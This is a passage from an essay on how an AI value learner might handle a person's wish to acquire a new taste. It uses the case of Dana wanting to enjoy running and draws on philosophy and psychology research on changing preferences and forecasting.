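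Shemmer applies this to new tastes. Suppose you have eaten only chocolate ice cream, and your informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that this does not justify your informed self in wanting you to want vanilla, because the discovery has no connection to anything you already want. Shemmer thinks you can't answer this by saying that you want pleasure, because a theory that explains well-being through desires can't use pleasure as an independent standard.

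A wish to acquire a taste connects the informed self's experience to the actual person. Dana already wants to come to enjoy running, so R's experience of finding it a pleasure after three months shows her how to get something she wants. Shemmer accepts advice of this kind, where the informed self's experience bears on the actual person's existing goals.

The drawback is that the person choosing may be ignorant. Lonnie might well choose the future self who had just finished a glass of milk, and Dana might be just as wrong about a runner's life. A designer could inform her before asking, but would then have to decide how much experience to give her and in what order, and different decisions might produce different wishes.

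Dana's judgment tonight also leaves out how R and M would see things. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes Paul, an artist who could go to art school and remain a struggling artist, or go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's preferences. Paul scores each combination of a life and a set of preferences from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. As an artist, he gives the struggling artist 0.8 and the successful banker 0.3. If he became the banker, he would give the successful banker 1. Going by his present preferences disregards how he would later see his own life, but going by his later ones neglects his present interest in what sort of person he becomes. Voorhoeve concludes that we should look for a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on preferences alone, such as a list of goods that people with many different outlooks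 can recognize.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* favours the later self more firmly. It argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, so Dana's present opinion of a runner's life would have no bearing on how good that life is for her. This is a plausible account of how well a life goes, but it doesn't settle Dana's choice, because R and M each rate an hour of their favourite activity 8. The selection rule uses Dana's wish to choose between them and leaves the ratings to the self she picks. In her case the two standpoints fit together fairly well, since Dana wants to become R and R would enjoy the evenings that follow.

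### Ranking, filtering and weighting

Dana's answer could guide the value learner in several ways. The version above uses her full ranking of R over M over B and follows the self she ranks first, so it selects running. This version needs little information. Dana makes every comparison between selves, and the value learner compares R's ratings only with each other, so nobody has to know whether R's 8 is as good as M's 8.

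A ranking ignores how strongly Dana feels. Even if she only slightly preferred R to M, M's love of music would get no weight. Exact ties are less of a problem. Railton allows that an informed self might find several sets of wants equally appealing, and he thinks a person's good would then be plural but not problematic. If Dana equally wanted to become R or M, the value learner could reasonably let her pick either on a whim.

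A filter uses less of Dana's answer because it only excludes selves she does not want to become, much as Armstrong's test only identifies the influences that a person disowns. If it excludes only B, R and M remain and still disagree, so the value learner needs another rule to choose between them. One apparently cautious rule is to pick the activity whose lowest rating from the remaining selves is highest. Running's lowest rating is 2 and music's is 3, but R and M both rate television 4. The system would then return Dana to watching television, an odd result because only the excluded self would have chosen it.

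The filter works better as a reason to stop and ask. People may find it easier to say who they don't want to become than to name one self they do. In Yudkowsky's plan, the AI similarly needs much less agreement and predictability to prevent something than to bring something about. Where people's wishes are too hard to predict, the AI should keep options open, and an early version should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. A system that followed this advice would stop encouraging more television and wait for Dana to choose between running and music.

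The third version turns Dana's answer into weights. Suppose R gets 0.6, M gets 0.3 and B gets 0.1. The value learner multiplies each self's ratings by her weight and adds the results:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Running:}\quad & 0.6(8) + 0.3(2) + 0.1(3) = 5.7 \\
\text{Classical music:}\quad & 0.6(3) + 0.3(8) + 0.1(3) = 4.5 \\
\text{Television:}\quad & 0.6(4) + 0.3(4) + 0.1(6) = 4.2
\end{aligned}
$$

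Running wins again, but now the strength of the wish matters, because running stays ahead of music only as long as R's weight is more than 1.2 times M's.

But this sum assumes that a point from R is worth the same as a point from M. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* treats such comparisons as a controversial extra assumption, and the result depends on it. If M scored more strictly than R, so that each of her points was worth two of R's, running would score 6.3 and music 6.9. The value learner would then choose music, even though Dana's wish had not changed. Dana's choices can't show whether M scores more strictly, because Dana is never R and M at once.

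One remedy is to put everybody on the same scale. Voorhoeve fixes the best possibility at 1 and the worst at 0, then places each of the others by asking what gamble between best and worst the person would find equally attractive. We can use the same endpoints and rescale each self's ratings so that her favourite activity gets 1 and her least favourite gets 0. With the same weights, running then scores 0.6, television 0.32 and music 0.3. Running is still first, but television now ranks above music. Using this scale also means assuming that B's 6 for television is equal to R's 8 for running.

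Averaging can also favour an option that hardly suits the wish. If R and M had each rated television 6 instead of 4, television would have scored 6.0 and beaten running, even though the only self who puts television first is the one Dana least wants to become. Also, after three months of running, Dana would be R rather than a blend of six parts R, three parts M and one part B, and no self would give running its average score of 5.7.

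The weights make more sense if they express the value learner's uncertainty about which self Dana wants to become. A system that is 60% confident she wants to become R might reasonably average in the ratings of M and B. If it is already clear that she wants to become R, including those ratings brings back the disagreement that her wish had settled. The ranking is the better choice for a clear wish like Dana's.

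### The poet who would hate the life

Some present wishes are clear but still make poor guides. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. He then lost the desire without thinking less of poetry, and he asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now. In a harsher version by Carroll and colleagues, Derek becomes a poet and grows averse to poetry.

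The selection rule handles the harsher case badly. Derek wishes above all to become the poet, so the value learner selects that self and must then follow the poet's preferences. But the poet would rather do almost anything than write another line, so the system would guide Derek into poetry and then out of it.

The rule fails because Derek wants to write poems whether or not he enjoys it, which is not a wish to acquire a taste. Dana, by contrast, wants to come to enjoy running. If she runs for six months and still rates it 2, she has not got what she wished for, and she can tell without a theory of well-being. The miserable runner she has become is not R, so her preference for becoming R gives the value learner no reason to keep her running.

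This check limits the loss when a plan fails. In the simple model of Dana's year, she starts as B, who rates running 3 and television 6, and three months of running should turn her into R, who rates running 8. If that doesn't work and the value learner goes back to television, her year totals 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21 points, compared with 24 for television alone. If it works and she keeps running, her year totals 3 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 27. Derek's assistant has no similar point at which to give up, because Derek's misery doesn't show that he has failed to become a poet.

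Part of the explanation is Parfit's distinction between desires that are conditional on their own persistence and desires that are not. If you want to swim when the moon rises, you may want to do so only if you still feel like it then. Many desires for things we expect to satisfy us work this way. Other desires are unconditional. You can wish, out of sympathy, that a stranger on a train will succeed in life, even though you know you will soon forget her. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* adds that ideals are unconditional too. Someone who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which he has become dishonest and no longer cares.

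Derek's ambition is unconditional in this sense. Dana's wish might be too, since she could go on wishing for years that she enjoyed running. But she is protected because only enjoyment can fulfil her wish. She can also feel whether she is enjoying herself, whereas the success of an ambition often depends on facts that a person can't feel. In another of Parfit's examples, a scientist wants above all to solve a certain problem. If he wrongly believes he has solved it, his experience is the same as if he were right, but his ambition has failed.

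The check detects only cases where someone fails to acquire the taste they wished for. Someone who wished to enjoy gambling, and came to enjoy it a great deal, would pass. The check also applies only to the part of a wish that concerns enjoyment. If Dana mostly wants to be the sort of person who runs, with the early mornings and the medals, her wish resembles Derek's ambition, and she might keep running for years while hating it.

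### More than obeying present preferences

Because Dana makes her wish tonight, the rule does, in a broad sense, follow her present preferences. Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences, which compare situations while a person's preferences stay fixed, from extended preferences, which compare combinations of a situation and a set of preferences. Dana's 6 for television and 2 for running reflect her limited preferences, while her wish to become R is an extended preference. She has both at once, so a system that serves only her first-order preferences leaves out part of what she wants now.

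The omission can be impossible to detect from behaviour. Voorhoeve imagines two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes to the same extent. One would gladly trade his taste for fine dining for a taste for music, as long as he had enough chances to enjoy it, and the other would not. A value learner that watched them order dinner couldn't tell them apart and would keep booking restaurants for both, but if it applied the selection rule, it would offer the first one concerts.

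The selection rule also lets the system change Dana's tastes, but only in a direction she has asked for. A system that optimizes initial reward does not help her outgrow television, and one that optimizes final reward can turn her into whoever is easiest to please.

The rule goes beyond obeying Dana, because once she has picked R, the value learner also follows preferences of R's that Dana never thought about. This often helps, since R knows better than Dana whether she would enjoy a running club or a solitary route along the river. But R may also have lost interest in the friends who used to come round to watch television, and Dana wished only for one new taste. To know which of R's preferences to follow, the value learner has to know what Dana meant when she said she wished she enjoyed running.

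## How to find out what a wish to acquire a taste asks for

When Dana says "I wish I liked running", she may want the pleasure other runners get from it. Other people say this because they want to be healthy and expect that enjoying exercise would make it easier to keep up. Some want people to think of them as runners, or believe that a sensible adult ought to like exercise. A value learner has to find out which reason Dana has, because how she would have to change to be satisfied depends on it.

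### What Dana might mean

| What Dana wants | Which self would satisfy her | A question that helps to tell |
|---|---|---|
| To enjoy running | R, or any other self who enjoys it | Would you want to like running even if it did nothing for your health or reputation? |
| To be healthy | Any healthy self, including one who swims | Would you still want to like running if a pill gave you the same health benefits? |
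| To be known as a runner | A self whom other people see running, even if she hates it | Would you still want to like running if nobody ever knew? |
| To like what she ought to like | A self who likes whatever Dana thinks people should like | Is a friend who never comes to like running making a mistake? |

The pill question removes health as a reason for wanting to enjoy running, to see whether the wish survives. If Dana would take the pill and happily go back to the sofa, she wanted health. Her answer to this hypothetical shows the value learner which substitutes she would accept. If she wants health, she may be just as pleased with swimming or cycling to work, and the system should suggest whichever she would find easiest to keep up. She would feel misunderstood by those suggestions if she wants to enjoy running itself.

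Imagining other pills can help tell other wishes apart. MPR News' *Take your exercise pill* (2012) describes an experiment on mice whose brains produced human Epo, a hormone best known for raising red blood cell counts. The mice ran better although their red blood cell counts had not increased. Gerald Weissmann, who edited the journal that published the work, suggested that scientists might one day put the motivation to exercise in a pill. That pill would motivate Dana to run, but she might still hate running. If she would turn it down and wait for one that made running pleasant, she wishes, in the strict sense, to acquire a taste.

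Asking Dana whether she would still want the taste if nobody knew she ran also makes her imagine running without friends, and she might say no because she was looking forward to the company. It would be better to ask whether she would still want the taste if her friends ran with her but nobody thought any better of her for it.

The question about a friend draws on a distinction from the philosopher Michael Smith, who contributed to the same 1989 symposium as Lewis. Smith argues that disapproving of someone implies that they have made a mistake, whereas disliking something about them does not. He finds it annoying when people grin constantly, but would readily consider getting rid of this dislike if someone gave him a way and a reason to do so. If Dana thinks of running in the same way, she will see her friend's indifference to it as a harmless difference. If she thinks her friend is falling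 short, her wish probably rests on a belief about how people should be, and it might disappear if she changed her mind about that.

Many people will have several of these reasons at once, so the value learner can ask how much weaker the wish would be without the health benefit or the admiration, instead of requiring a yes or no answer.

Senderowicz (2024), in *The first-person perspective and second-order desires*, argues that people who want to have a desire, and don't want it merely as a means, must already have it. If that is right, Dana's wish to want to run would add nothing to what she already wants. But the argument doesn't apply to a wish for enjoyment. Even if Dana already wants to run in some sense, she rates an hour of it 2, and wanting to enjoy it more doesn't raise that rating.

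### How much, at what cost, by what route and by when

Even if Dana does want to enjoy running, the value learner still doesn't know how much she wants to enjoy it. Discussing Lewis's view of valuing, Smith distinguishes the strength of a second-order desire from the strength of the first-order desire it is for. Dana could strongly want to like running a little, or have only a weak wish to love it.

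The difference has a large effect on her evenings. R rates running 8, television 4 and classical music 3. With $\beta$ at 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that R would run on 97.6% of evenings. Dana may only want to run three times a week. If her ratings for television and music stayed at 6 and 3, the rating $x$ that running would need is given by

$$\frac{e^{x}}{e^{x} + e^{6} + e^{3}} = \frac{3}{7}$$

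which gives $x \approx 5.8$. A Dana who liked running slightly less than television would run as often as she wanted to, so becoming R would overshoot. She may have ranked R first only because her friend did not describe anyone in between.

The value learner also needs to know what Dana would give up. In the simple model of her year, she rates running 3 for the first three months, when she could have watched television, which she rates 6. R also enjoys television less than Dana does now, and Dana may not have realized that acquiring the taste would have this effect. The value learner could ask whether she would accept three months of evenings that she enjoyed half as much, and whether she would mind losing some of her pleasure in television.

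Dana may also accept some ways of acquiring the taste and not others. She might welcome practice and company, put up with reminders on her phone, and refuse a drug. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) ran four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their own traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. So Dana's answer may depend on whether she sees enjoying exercise as a useful skill or as part of her character. People's views about whether an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. A value learner should therefore ask Dana what she would take, rather than infer it from what she thinks others should be allowed to take. People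 were also more interested in a drug when advertising lines presented it as enabling their fundamental self, so a system that asks about drugs has to avoid wording that promotes them.

Dana's deadline determines which trial histories are feasible. If she wants to enjoy running in time for a race in three months, a plan that begins with running may be the only one that works. If she is happy to wait two years, the slower plan that alternates running with music also becomes possible.

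### Ways of measuring the wish

The easiest method is to ask, but people often answer questions to which they had no answer a moment earlier. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on decades of psychological research showing that people build many preferences on the spot, from whatever considerations seem relevant. It distinguishes three reasons why answers vary:

- The person weighs legitimate considerations differently in different contexts. Dana may wish for the taste more strongly after getting out of breath on the stairs.
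- The person has no underlying preference and answers anyway, which researchers call a non-attitude.
- The answer follows the wording of the question or the order of the options.

A value learner can learn something about what Dana wants only in the first case, but a single answer looks the same in all three. Asking may even create a wish that she did not have before.

Another method is to describe B, R and M to Dana and have her rate how much she would like to become each one. This tells the value learner how strong her preferences are, which a ranking leaves out, but ratings and choices can disagree. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people would choose one option and yet put a higher number on the one they had rejected. Dana might likewise pick R over M and then give M the higher rating.

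She may still have a stable wish despite this. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) starts from the fact that every measurement of preferences contains some noise, and that there is no reason to expect the same noise in choices as in valuations. It develops tests of whether stable preferences could underlie both kinds of answer, and its data suggest that the noise does differ between them. The paper deals with attitudes to risk, but the same problem arises here, so the system should repeat each measurement before it treats a mismatch as a change of mind. Ratings of future selves also depend on how those selves are described. If R's description mentions the sunrise over the river and M's mentions the price of concert tickets, Dana's ratings partly reflect which details were chosen. Even with fair descriptions, it remains unclear how well she can imagine enjoying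 something she now dislikes.

#### Money and commitments

Dana might think harder about her answer if she had to pay to acquire the taste. The value learner could ask how much she would pay for a coach who promised to make running enjoyable. Her offer would depend on her income as well as her wish, so a poor person who offers $20 may want the taste more than a rich person who offers $200. Her offer would also include whatever she would pay for better health, unless the value learner brought the pill into the question again.

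Unfamiliar options cause further problems. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) study people who must spend resources to learn how much they value something. Standard methods give them too little reason to learn, or encourage them to learn the wrong things, and there are sharp limits on what any designer can find out. Where those limits don't apply, Camara and colleagues propose first having participants predict the results of the standard method. Their proposal is meant for market research and collective decisions, so a system that serves one person would need to adapt it. But their concern also applies to Dana, who could name a price for R's love of running without considering what having it would be like.

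A commitment is a stronger signal than a price in one respect, because Dana has to act on it. She might deposit $200 and get it back only if she runs twice a week until June. If she agrees, she probably wants to run. If she refuses, she may lack the wish, or she may expect to fail and lose the money. If she wants to enjoy running, she might also reasonably object that the contract would only make her run.

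#### Past attempts

Dana's history may be better evidence than any of her answers. *Stanovich on CEV*, a LessWrong post, quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich on a smoker called John, who would prefer to prefer not to smoke. John can also rank that preference against his preference for smoking. If he ranks the wish higher, Stanovich expects him to feel more pressure to act on it, such as by joining a programme to quit smoking, seeing a doctor or staying out of smoky bars. If he ranks smoking higher, he may take no strong steps and gradually lose the wish.

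The kind of attempt matters as well as the number. If Dana has tried prettier routes, slower paces and running with a friend, she has been looking for a way to enjoy it. If she bought a heart-rate monitor and stopped when her blood pressure improved, she probably wanted to be healthier. If she posted every run online and gave up when people stopped commenting, she probably wanted their attention. But a lack of recent attempts is hard to interpret, because people also stop trying when they are short of time or have failed often enough to lose hope.

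#### Asking again

Any of these measurements could be a fluke, so it makes sense to repeat them. *Moral Change or Noise* shows how much answers can change. Participants read eight facts about each of two hypothetical patients, such as their number of dependent children and their years on the waiting list, and chose which patient should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the facts shuffled so that people would not recognize them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the same question changed about 6–20% of the time. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more divided between the two.

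These were moral choices about strangers, so the figures don't tell us how often people change their minds about tastes they would like to have. They do suggest that Dana's answers will vary most where the selves are close rivals, as R and M may be. Suppose each answer departs from her settled view 15% of the time, independently of the others. If the value learner asks three times and goes with the majority, its chance of getting her view wrong falls to about 6%:

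$$3(0.15)^2(0.85) + (0.15)^3 \approx 0.06$$

Repetition removes only random variation. If the wording pushes Dana towards R, it will push her the same way all three times. She might also change her mind for good reasons between sessions, and a majority vote would then hold her to a view she had abandoned.

The kidney study had this problem too. Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. *Moral Change or Noise* concludes that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well.

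#### Dialogue with a language model

A language model can ask for those reasons and follow up on the answers. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems need this kind of information because a ranking of options does not record the reasons behind it. Someone who ranks their career above their relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and the ranking is the same either way. They think that adding meta-preferences does not fix this by itself, since a designer still has to supply an outside idea of which preferences are authentic. Dana's case supports this, because "I prefer to prefer running" fits every row of the table above.

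They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that include what a value is for and how it relates to others. Their main example is an earlier project by Klingefjord and colleagues, which treats values as criteria that people use to make choices and see as more than a means to something else. A language model interviewed people about difficult cases, including how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first said the chatbot should tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. When the interviewer asked them to reflect, they talked about giving her the chance to consult mentors with more life experience and about connecting the choice to her own faith. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair. This is encouraging, but people can find an interview fair even if it misunderstood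 them.

Edelman and colleagues also describe an assistant whose user expresses an interest in "healthy living". The assistant asks what the user cares about instead of trying to improve their test results, and might learn that they value vitality and joy in physical activity. A similar conversation with Dana could cover the pill, her reputation and her friend in a few minutes, then go on to costs and deadlines.

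The interviewer has to know what to look for, though. Edelman and colleagues point out that a system could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so choosing a few useful ones already takes some theory of what values are. They also warn that, after a long conversation, it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what the model suggested and they accepted. If the model asks Dana, "Is it perhaps the feeling of freedom you're after?", she may well say yes. It would be safer to let her describe the wish in her own words first, record which ideas came from the model, and check later whether she still mentions the feeling of freedom unprompted.

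### Wanting a taste or admiring it

All these methods rely partly on Dana's word, and some people think such statements deserve little trust. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that people who spend their time on things others disapprove of say they want to change partly because they are supposed to say so. Writing for Econlib (2014), he points to the small market for commitments. One website advertised that its users had staked more than $17 million and avoided smoking some 2.5 million cigarettes. Caplan calls that impressive for a start-up but an abject failure by national standards, and infers that few people really want help with self-control.

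People need not be lying for this to be true. *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* quotes a commenter who suspects that people claim weak will to signal admirable preferences they don't have, and adds that the signal works better if they believe it. This makes the question about nobody knowing less reliable. If Dana has convinced herself that she longs to enjoy running, she will sincerely say that she would want it in secret too. A commenter on *Stanovich on CEV* raises the same problem, asking how to tell a real second-order preference from the belief that it is good to think smoking is bad. Another replies that we should ask whether smoking actually is bad. The answer might help John decide what to want, but it doesn't show what he wants now.

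Caplan's preferred test is whether incentives could change what a person does. If an alcoholic would stop drinking at gunpoint, Caplan concludes that they were able to stop all along and preferred not to. Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, replies that the test doesn't distinguish "goals", which are preferences people want to have, from "urges", which they would rather be without. Alexander imagines a man who wants to stay sober for his family with a strength of 100 and has an urge to drink with a strength of 200, so he drinks. A drug lowers the urge to 180. A support group, a therapist, a threat from his boss, a $20,000 deposit and a book on self-control together raise his motivation to stay sober to 190, and he stops drinking. He cared about his family the whole time, even when his behaviour suggested otherwise.

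The gun test is even less useful for Dana's wish, because a gun could make her run but could not make her enjoy it. Alexander similarly argues that people can't switch off anxiety under threat, so Caplan's own test should count it as a constraint. By that standard, Dana's dislike of running is also a constraint, and her evenings on the sofa don't show that she is content to dislike it.

Those evenings are almost no evidence of whether Dana wishes she liked running or only admires runners. Her current tastes would be the same in either case, as with Voorhoeve's two gourmands, so she would spend her evenings the same way.

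The value learner would learn more by making an offer that the two Danas would treat differently, such as a free month of easy runs with a patient friend, with nobody else knowing. Suppose that 80% of people with a genuine wish would accept, compared with 20% of those who only admire the taste. If the value learner first thought the two equally likely, her acceptance would raise the probability of a genuine wish to 80%, and her refusal would lower it to 20%. Real percentages would be harder to get, and a Dana who has convinced herself might accept once to protect her good opinion of herself. But the offer takes little effort to make, she can stop whenever she likes, and if her wish is genuine, the runs also give her a start on the taste.

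## How well people know the tastes they wish to acquire

Dana has to form her wish before she has the taste. When she says she wants to enjoy running, she states an aim, but she probably also expects that running will become more pleasant with practice, that three months will be enough, and that she will end up about as keen as R. She could be right about what she wants and still be badly wrong about how three months of running would change her. Some philosophers doubt that a person in her position can even know what she is aiming at.

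### A student who wants to love music

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls the work of coming to value something new "aspiration". Her main example is a music appreciation class, which Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells with two students. Brad wants a good grade and would happily get one without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any shortcut that brought her no closer to valuing music for its own sake. She doesn't yet value music that way, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She also can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class.

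In an interview excerpted by Leiter Reports (2018), Callard argues that Jane can't be taking the class simply because classical music is valuable, since she needs the class to see that value. Callard concludes that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, which has two parts. One appeals to her current interest in grades and chocolate. The other is the value of music, which she will grasp fully only if she succeeds.

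Callard gives several arguments that a simpler account, on which Jane desires to desire music, explains too little. In a passage that Katsafanas quotes, she argues that Jane's present desire for music could explain why Jane tries to satisfy that desire, but not why she tries to strengthen it. Approving of a value also doesn't produce it. Callard imagines a feminist who concludes that, given her other values, she ought to care about a form of activism, but who still doesn't care about it.

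She could then set out to change herself, but Callard sees a dilemma here, adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values the person already holds, she is only working out what those values imply. If it doesn't, she did not bring about the change herself. For Callard, the first case includes joining a gym for one's health in the hope of developing an inclination to exercise. She calls this self-cultivation rather than aspiration.

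Callard solves this by letting the later self set the standard. The aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become, tries to understand her, and succeeds or fails by that person's standards. This reverses the selection rule, under which Dana judges R tonight. It is also a problem for any value learner that extrapolates from present desires. Callard's chapter *Proleptic Reasons* argues that learning to value something is not a way of satisfying values one already has, so rational extrapolation from current desires will not uncover the reasons for learning to value it.

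#### Testing the argument on running

Katsafanas tests the argument on his own experience. He used to detest running but wanted to enjoy it. He liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, but he wanted to stop at every moment of a run. He kept at it, and running became nearly effortless. He also began to notice pleasures he had missed, such as his control over his own fatigue, and in the end he loved running itself.

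He thinks none of this needs a new kind of reason. Early on, his other desires gave him enough reason to run, and later he had more reasons and fewer drawbacks. A single desire may be unable to explain its own growth, but people hardly ever act on a single desire. He also finds Jane's vagueness ordinary, since people can argue with friends intentionally without knowing all their own motives. Jane can at least point to people she respects who love music and say she wants to find out why.

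Wolfson (2024) complains in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard's student hardly seems to want to listen to music at all. On his account, someone who sets out to acquire a taste is already partly acquainted with the thing, and that acquaintance draws them on. He thinks Callard mentions this partial acquaintance but leaves it out of her theory, which makes aspiration look more mysterious than it is.

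These objections seem right about Dana. She knows what it is like to enjoy things, she has been on runs, and she may have liked parts of them. Her wish only has to indicate which taste she wants, because practice can create the taste. A second-order preference can indicate this even if Callard is right that it can't fully explain how people change.

Callard is still right that a beginner's description of the goal is incomplete. A value learner that took Katsafanas's early list literally might have sent him hiking, which also offers fresh air, a clear head and a challenge. He would then have missed the pleasure of mastering his fatigue, which he learned to notice only by running. Dana's description of what she wants from classical music could be even less complete, since she may be able to say little more than that she would like to hear whatever M hears.

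### When the experience is out of reach

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, has done the most to argue that such gaps can defeat rational choice. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, love their new lives and urge you to join them, but they say no human can understand what it is like. You can't compare the two lives by imagining each from the inside, and your friends' enthusiasm is hard to use as a guide because they now have the preferences of vampires.

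A smaller example involves durian, a pungent fruit that some people love and others find revolting. Paul argues that if you have eaten pineapple but never durian, you can't choose between them based on which taste you prefer, because you can't yet assign a value to the taste of durian. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes who you are. Tasting durian for the first time is only epistemically transformative. Having a first child is usually transformative in both ways and, unlike eating durian, can't be tried briefly first.

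Paul's argument also applies to higher-order preferences, so someone who can't compare two lives may not get round the problem by asking what kind of person they want to be. You can't prefer to have a vampire's tastes because of what it would be like to have them unless you know what that is like. Becoming a vampire might also change your higher-order preferences, so that you would then approve of being one whatever you had thought beforehand.

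Paul recommends choosing based on whether you want to discover who you will become. That desire is also a preference about your future self, but it doesn't favour any particular taste. Dana could be equally curious about life as a runner and life as a listener. Her curiosity would then give a value learner a reason to help her try something new, but not to pick R over M.

Running is much less mysterious to Dana than being a vampire, because she only has to imagine a new combination of familiar things. She might still imagine it badly.

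### Pettigrew on wishes and unknown tastes

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, and noticed that becoming a parent might change what he valued. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) discusses what he calls the Utility of Utility Solution, the idea that higher-order preferences should settle such decisions. His example is someone who enjoys reality television and spy fiction but would prefer to enjoy Handel and Virginia Woolf. Under this solution, that person should do whatever gives them the tastes they would like to have.

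Pettigrew thinks this is the right answer in some cases. One of his characters, Giang, values seriousness and sees no point in joking, but would like to care a little less about seriousness and a little more about frivolity. Giang's friend Gail has the balance he wants, and he is sure that her company would gradually change him, so he should spend more time with her. His case is easy partly because he can observe the tastes he wants in Gail and doesn't have to imagine them.

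Pettigrew rejects it as a general solution, though, for two reasons. First, second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. Someone who is glad to be child-free may become a parent who is glad to prefer parenthood, and then it is unclear which second-order preference to consult. Second, he sees no principled reason to side with the higher order when the two conflict. If you believe that it is below 15°C but deny that it is below 30°C, you have to change one of these opinions, but it could be either. Similarly, Dana could resolve the conflict by coming to accept a preference for television.

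Pettigrew's own solution is to average the ratings of a person's past, present and future selves. This average must include selves who don't exist yet, so he also has to answer Paul. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a later summary, compares a person to a corporate entity made up of selves with different values.

He does so by treating a person's unknown tastes like any other unknown fact. If you don't know whether you would love or hate durian, you can give each possibility a probability and take the expected value:

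$$V(a) = \sum_i P(u_i \mid a)\; u_i(a)$$

Here $a$ is an option, each $u_i$ is one way you might turn out to value things, and $P(u_i \mid a)$ is how likely that is if you choose $a$. The sum works like the expected value of the untried mango, except that it averages over tastes you might have. If durian's expected rating is below your rating for pineapple, you can sensibly order the pineapple without having tasted durian.

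Paul anticipates this sort of answer. She agrees that people could decide based on general facts about how others respond to an experience, but finds this unsatisfying for choices that shape a life, where people care what the experience will be like for them. Paul (2019) adds that you can tell a woman that motherhood will make her happier without giving her any idea of what being a mother will be like.

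That is a good objection to leaving the whole decision to statistics, but it is weaker against a value learner that uses them for only part of it. The system needs an estimate of how R would rate running, and statistics can supply one without showing how running feels to R. Dana still has to say whether she wants to become someone like R, and for that she needs some picture of R's life as well as the estimated rating.

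### How well people predict their own changes in taste

Pettigrew recalls telling his brother that he might learn to like broccoli. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat broccoli, which he hated. The reply is funny because he is judging future meals by his current tastes. In experiments, people often make the same mistake in less obvious ways.

Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, ran some of the first direct tests. In one experiment, on eight consecutive working days, people ate a helping of their favourite ice cream while listening to the same piece of music, and rated both. After the first session, they predicted the ratings they would give the next day and on the last day. These predictions should have been easy, because nearly everyone has eaten ice cream and heard a song too often.

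Plain low-fat yogurt was less familiar. After one spoonful, people expected to like a full helping the next day about as much, but they liked it much less. Over the following days they came to dislike it less, which most had not predicted either. People also differed a great deal, with some growing fonder of what they were eating or hearing and others growing tired of it. The changes people predicted for themselves had almost no correlation with the changes they experienced.

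The experiments lasted only about a week, and the participants had no long-standing wish to enjoy yogurt. Someone who has wanted a taste for years may have thought about it harder. But Dana's forecast is more difficult in other ways, since it covers months instead of days and a change in her body as well as her tastes. On this evidence, a value learner should give little weight to her prediction that she will rate running 8.

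Researchers have suggested several reasons for such errors. One, according to *Predicting Hunger*, is that people tend to predict what they will want by starting from what they want now and adjusting for expected changes, and they give their current desires heavy weight even when these are a poor guide. In the paper's experiment, workers chose snacks a week ahead, and their choices depended partly on how hungry they were when they chose. If Dana makes her forecast on the sofa after a bad day, her tiredness may affect her estimate of how she will feel about running in June.

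She may also have the wrong theory of how tastes develop. *Intuitive Hedonics* used questionnaires to compare people's beliefs about liking with effects psychologists had already established. People expected to get used to things in many situations, but they probably did not believe that exposure alone can make them like something more. Someone with those beliefs would be more likely to expect repetition to dull a pleasure than to create one.

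People can also mispredict what they will like because they misjudge the time between occasions. *Is variety the spice of life?* discusses evidence that people underestimate their liking for repetition because they imagine the occasions closer together than they will be. In a 1995 experiment by Read and Loewenstein, drawing attention to the intervals reduced people's mistaken preference for variety. Dana may dread forty runs because she imagines them as one long run, even though she would have two days to recover after each.

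### Exercise, enjoyment and attendance

Research on exercise comes closer to Dana's wish, but much of it measures whether people go to a gym. Those studies need to be considered separately from studies of how exercise feels.

*The Invisible Benefits of Exercise* (Ruby et al., 2011) describes four studies in which a total of 279 adults either predicted how much they would enjoy a workout or reported how they felt after one. People underestimated how much they would enjoy exercise, whether it was yoga, Pilates, aerobics or weight training, moderate or hard, alone or in a group. The researchers attribute this to people focusing too much on the beginning of a workout, which is usually the worst part. When the researchers counteracted this focus, people expected to enjoy exercise more and were more inclined to do it.

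A later experiment by Bethany Kwan and colleagues partly supports this. Jarrett (2017) reports that they tried to help 101 healthy young adults stick to a new exercise routine by making their expectations more positive. The main intervention had disappointing results, but participants again tended to enjoy exercise more than they expected. Correcting people's forecasts may therefore be easier than changing their behavior.

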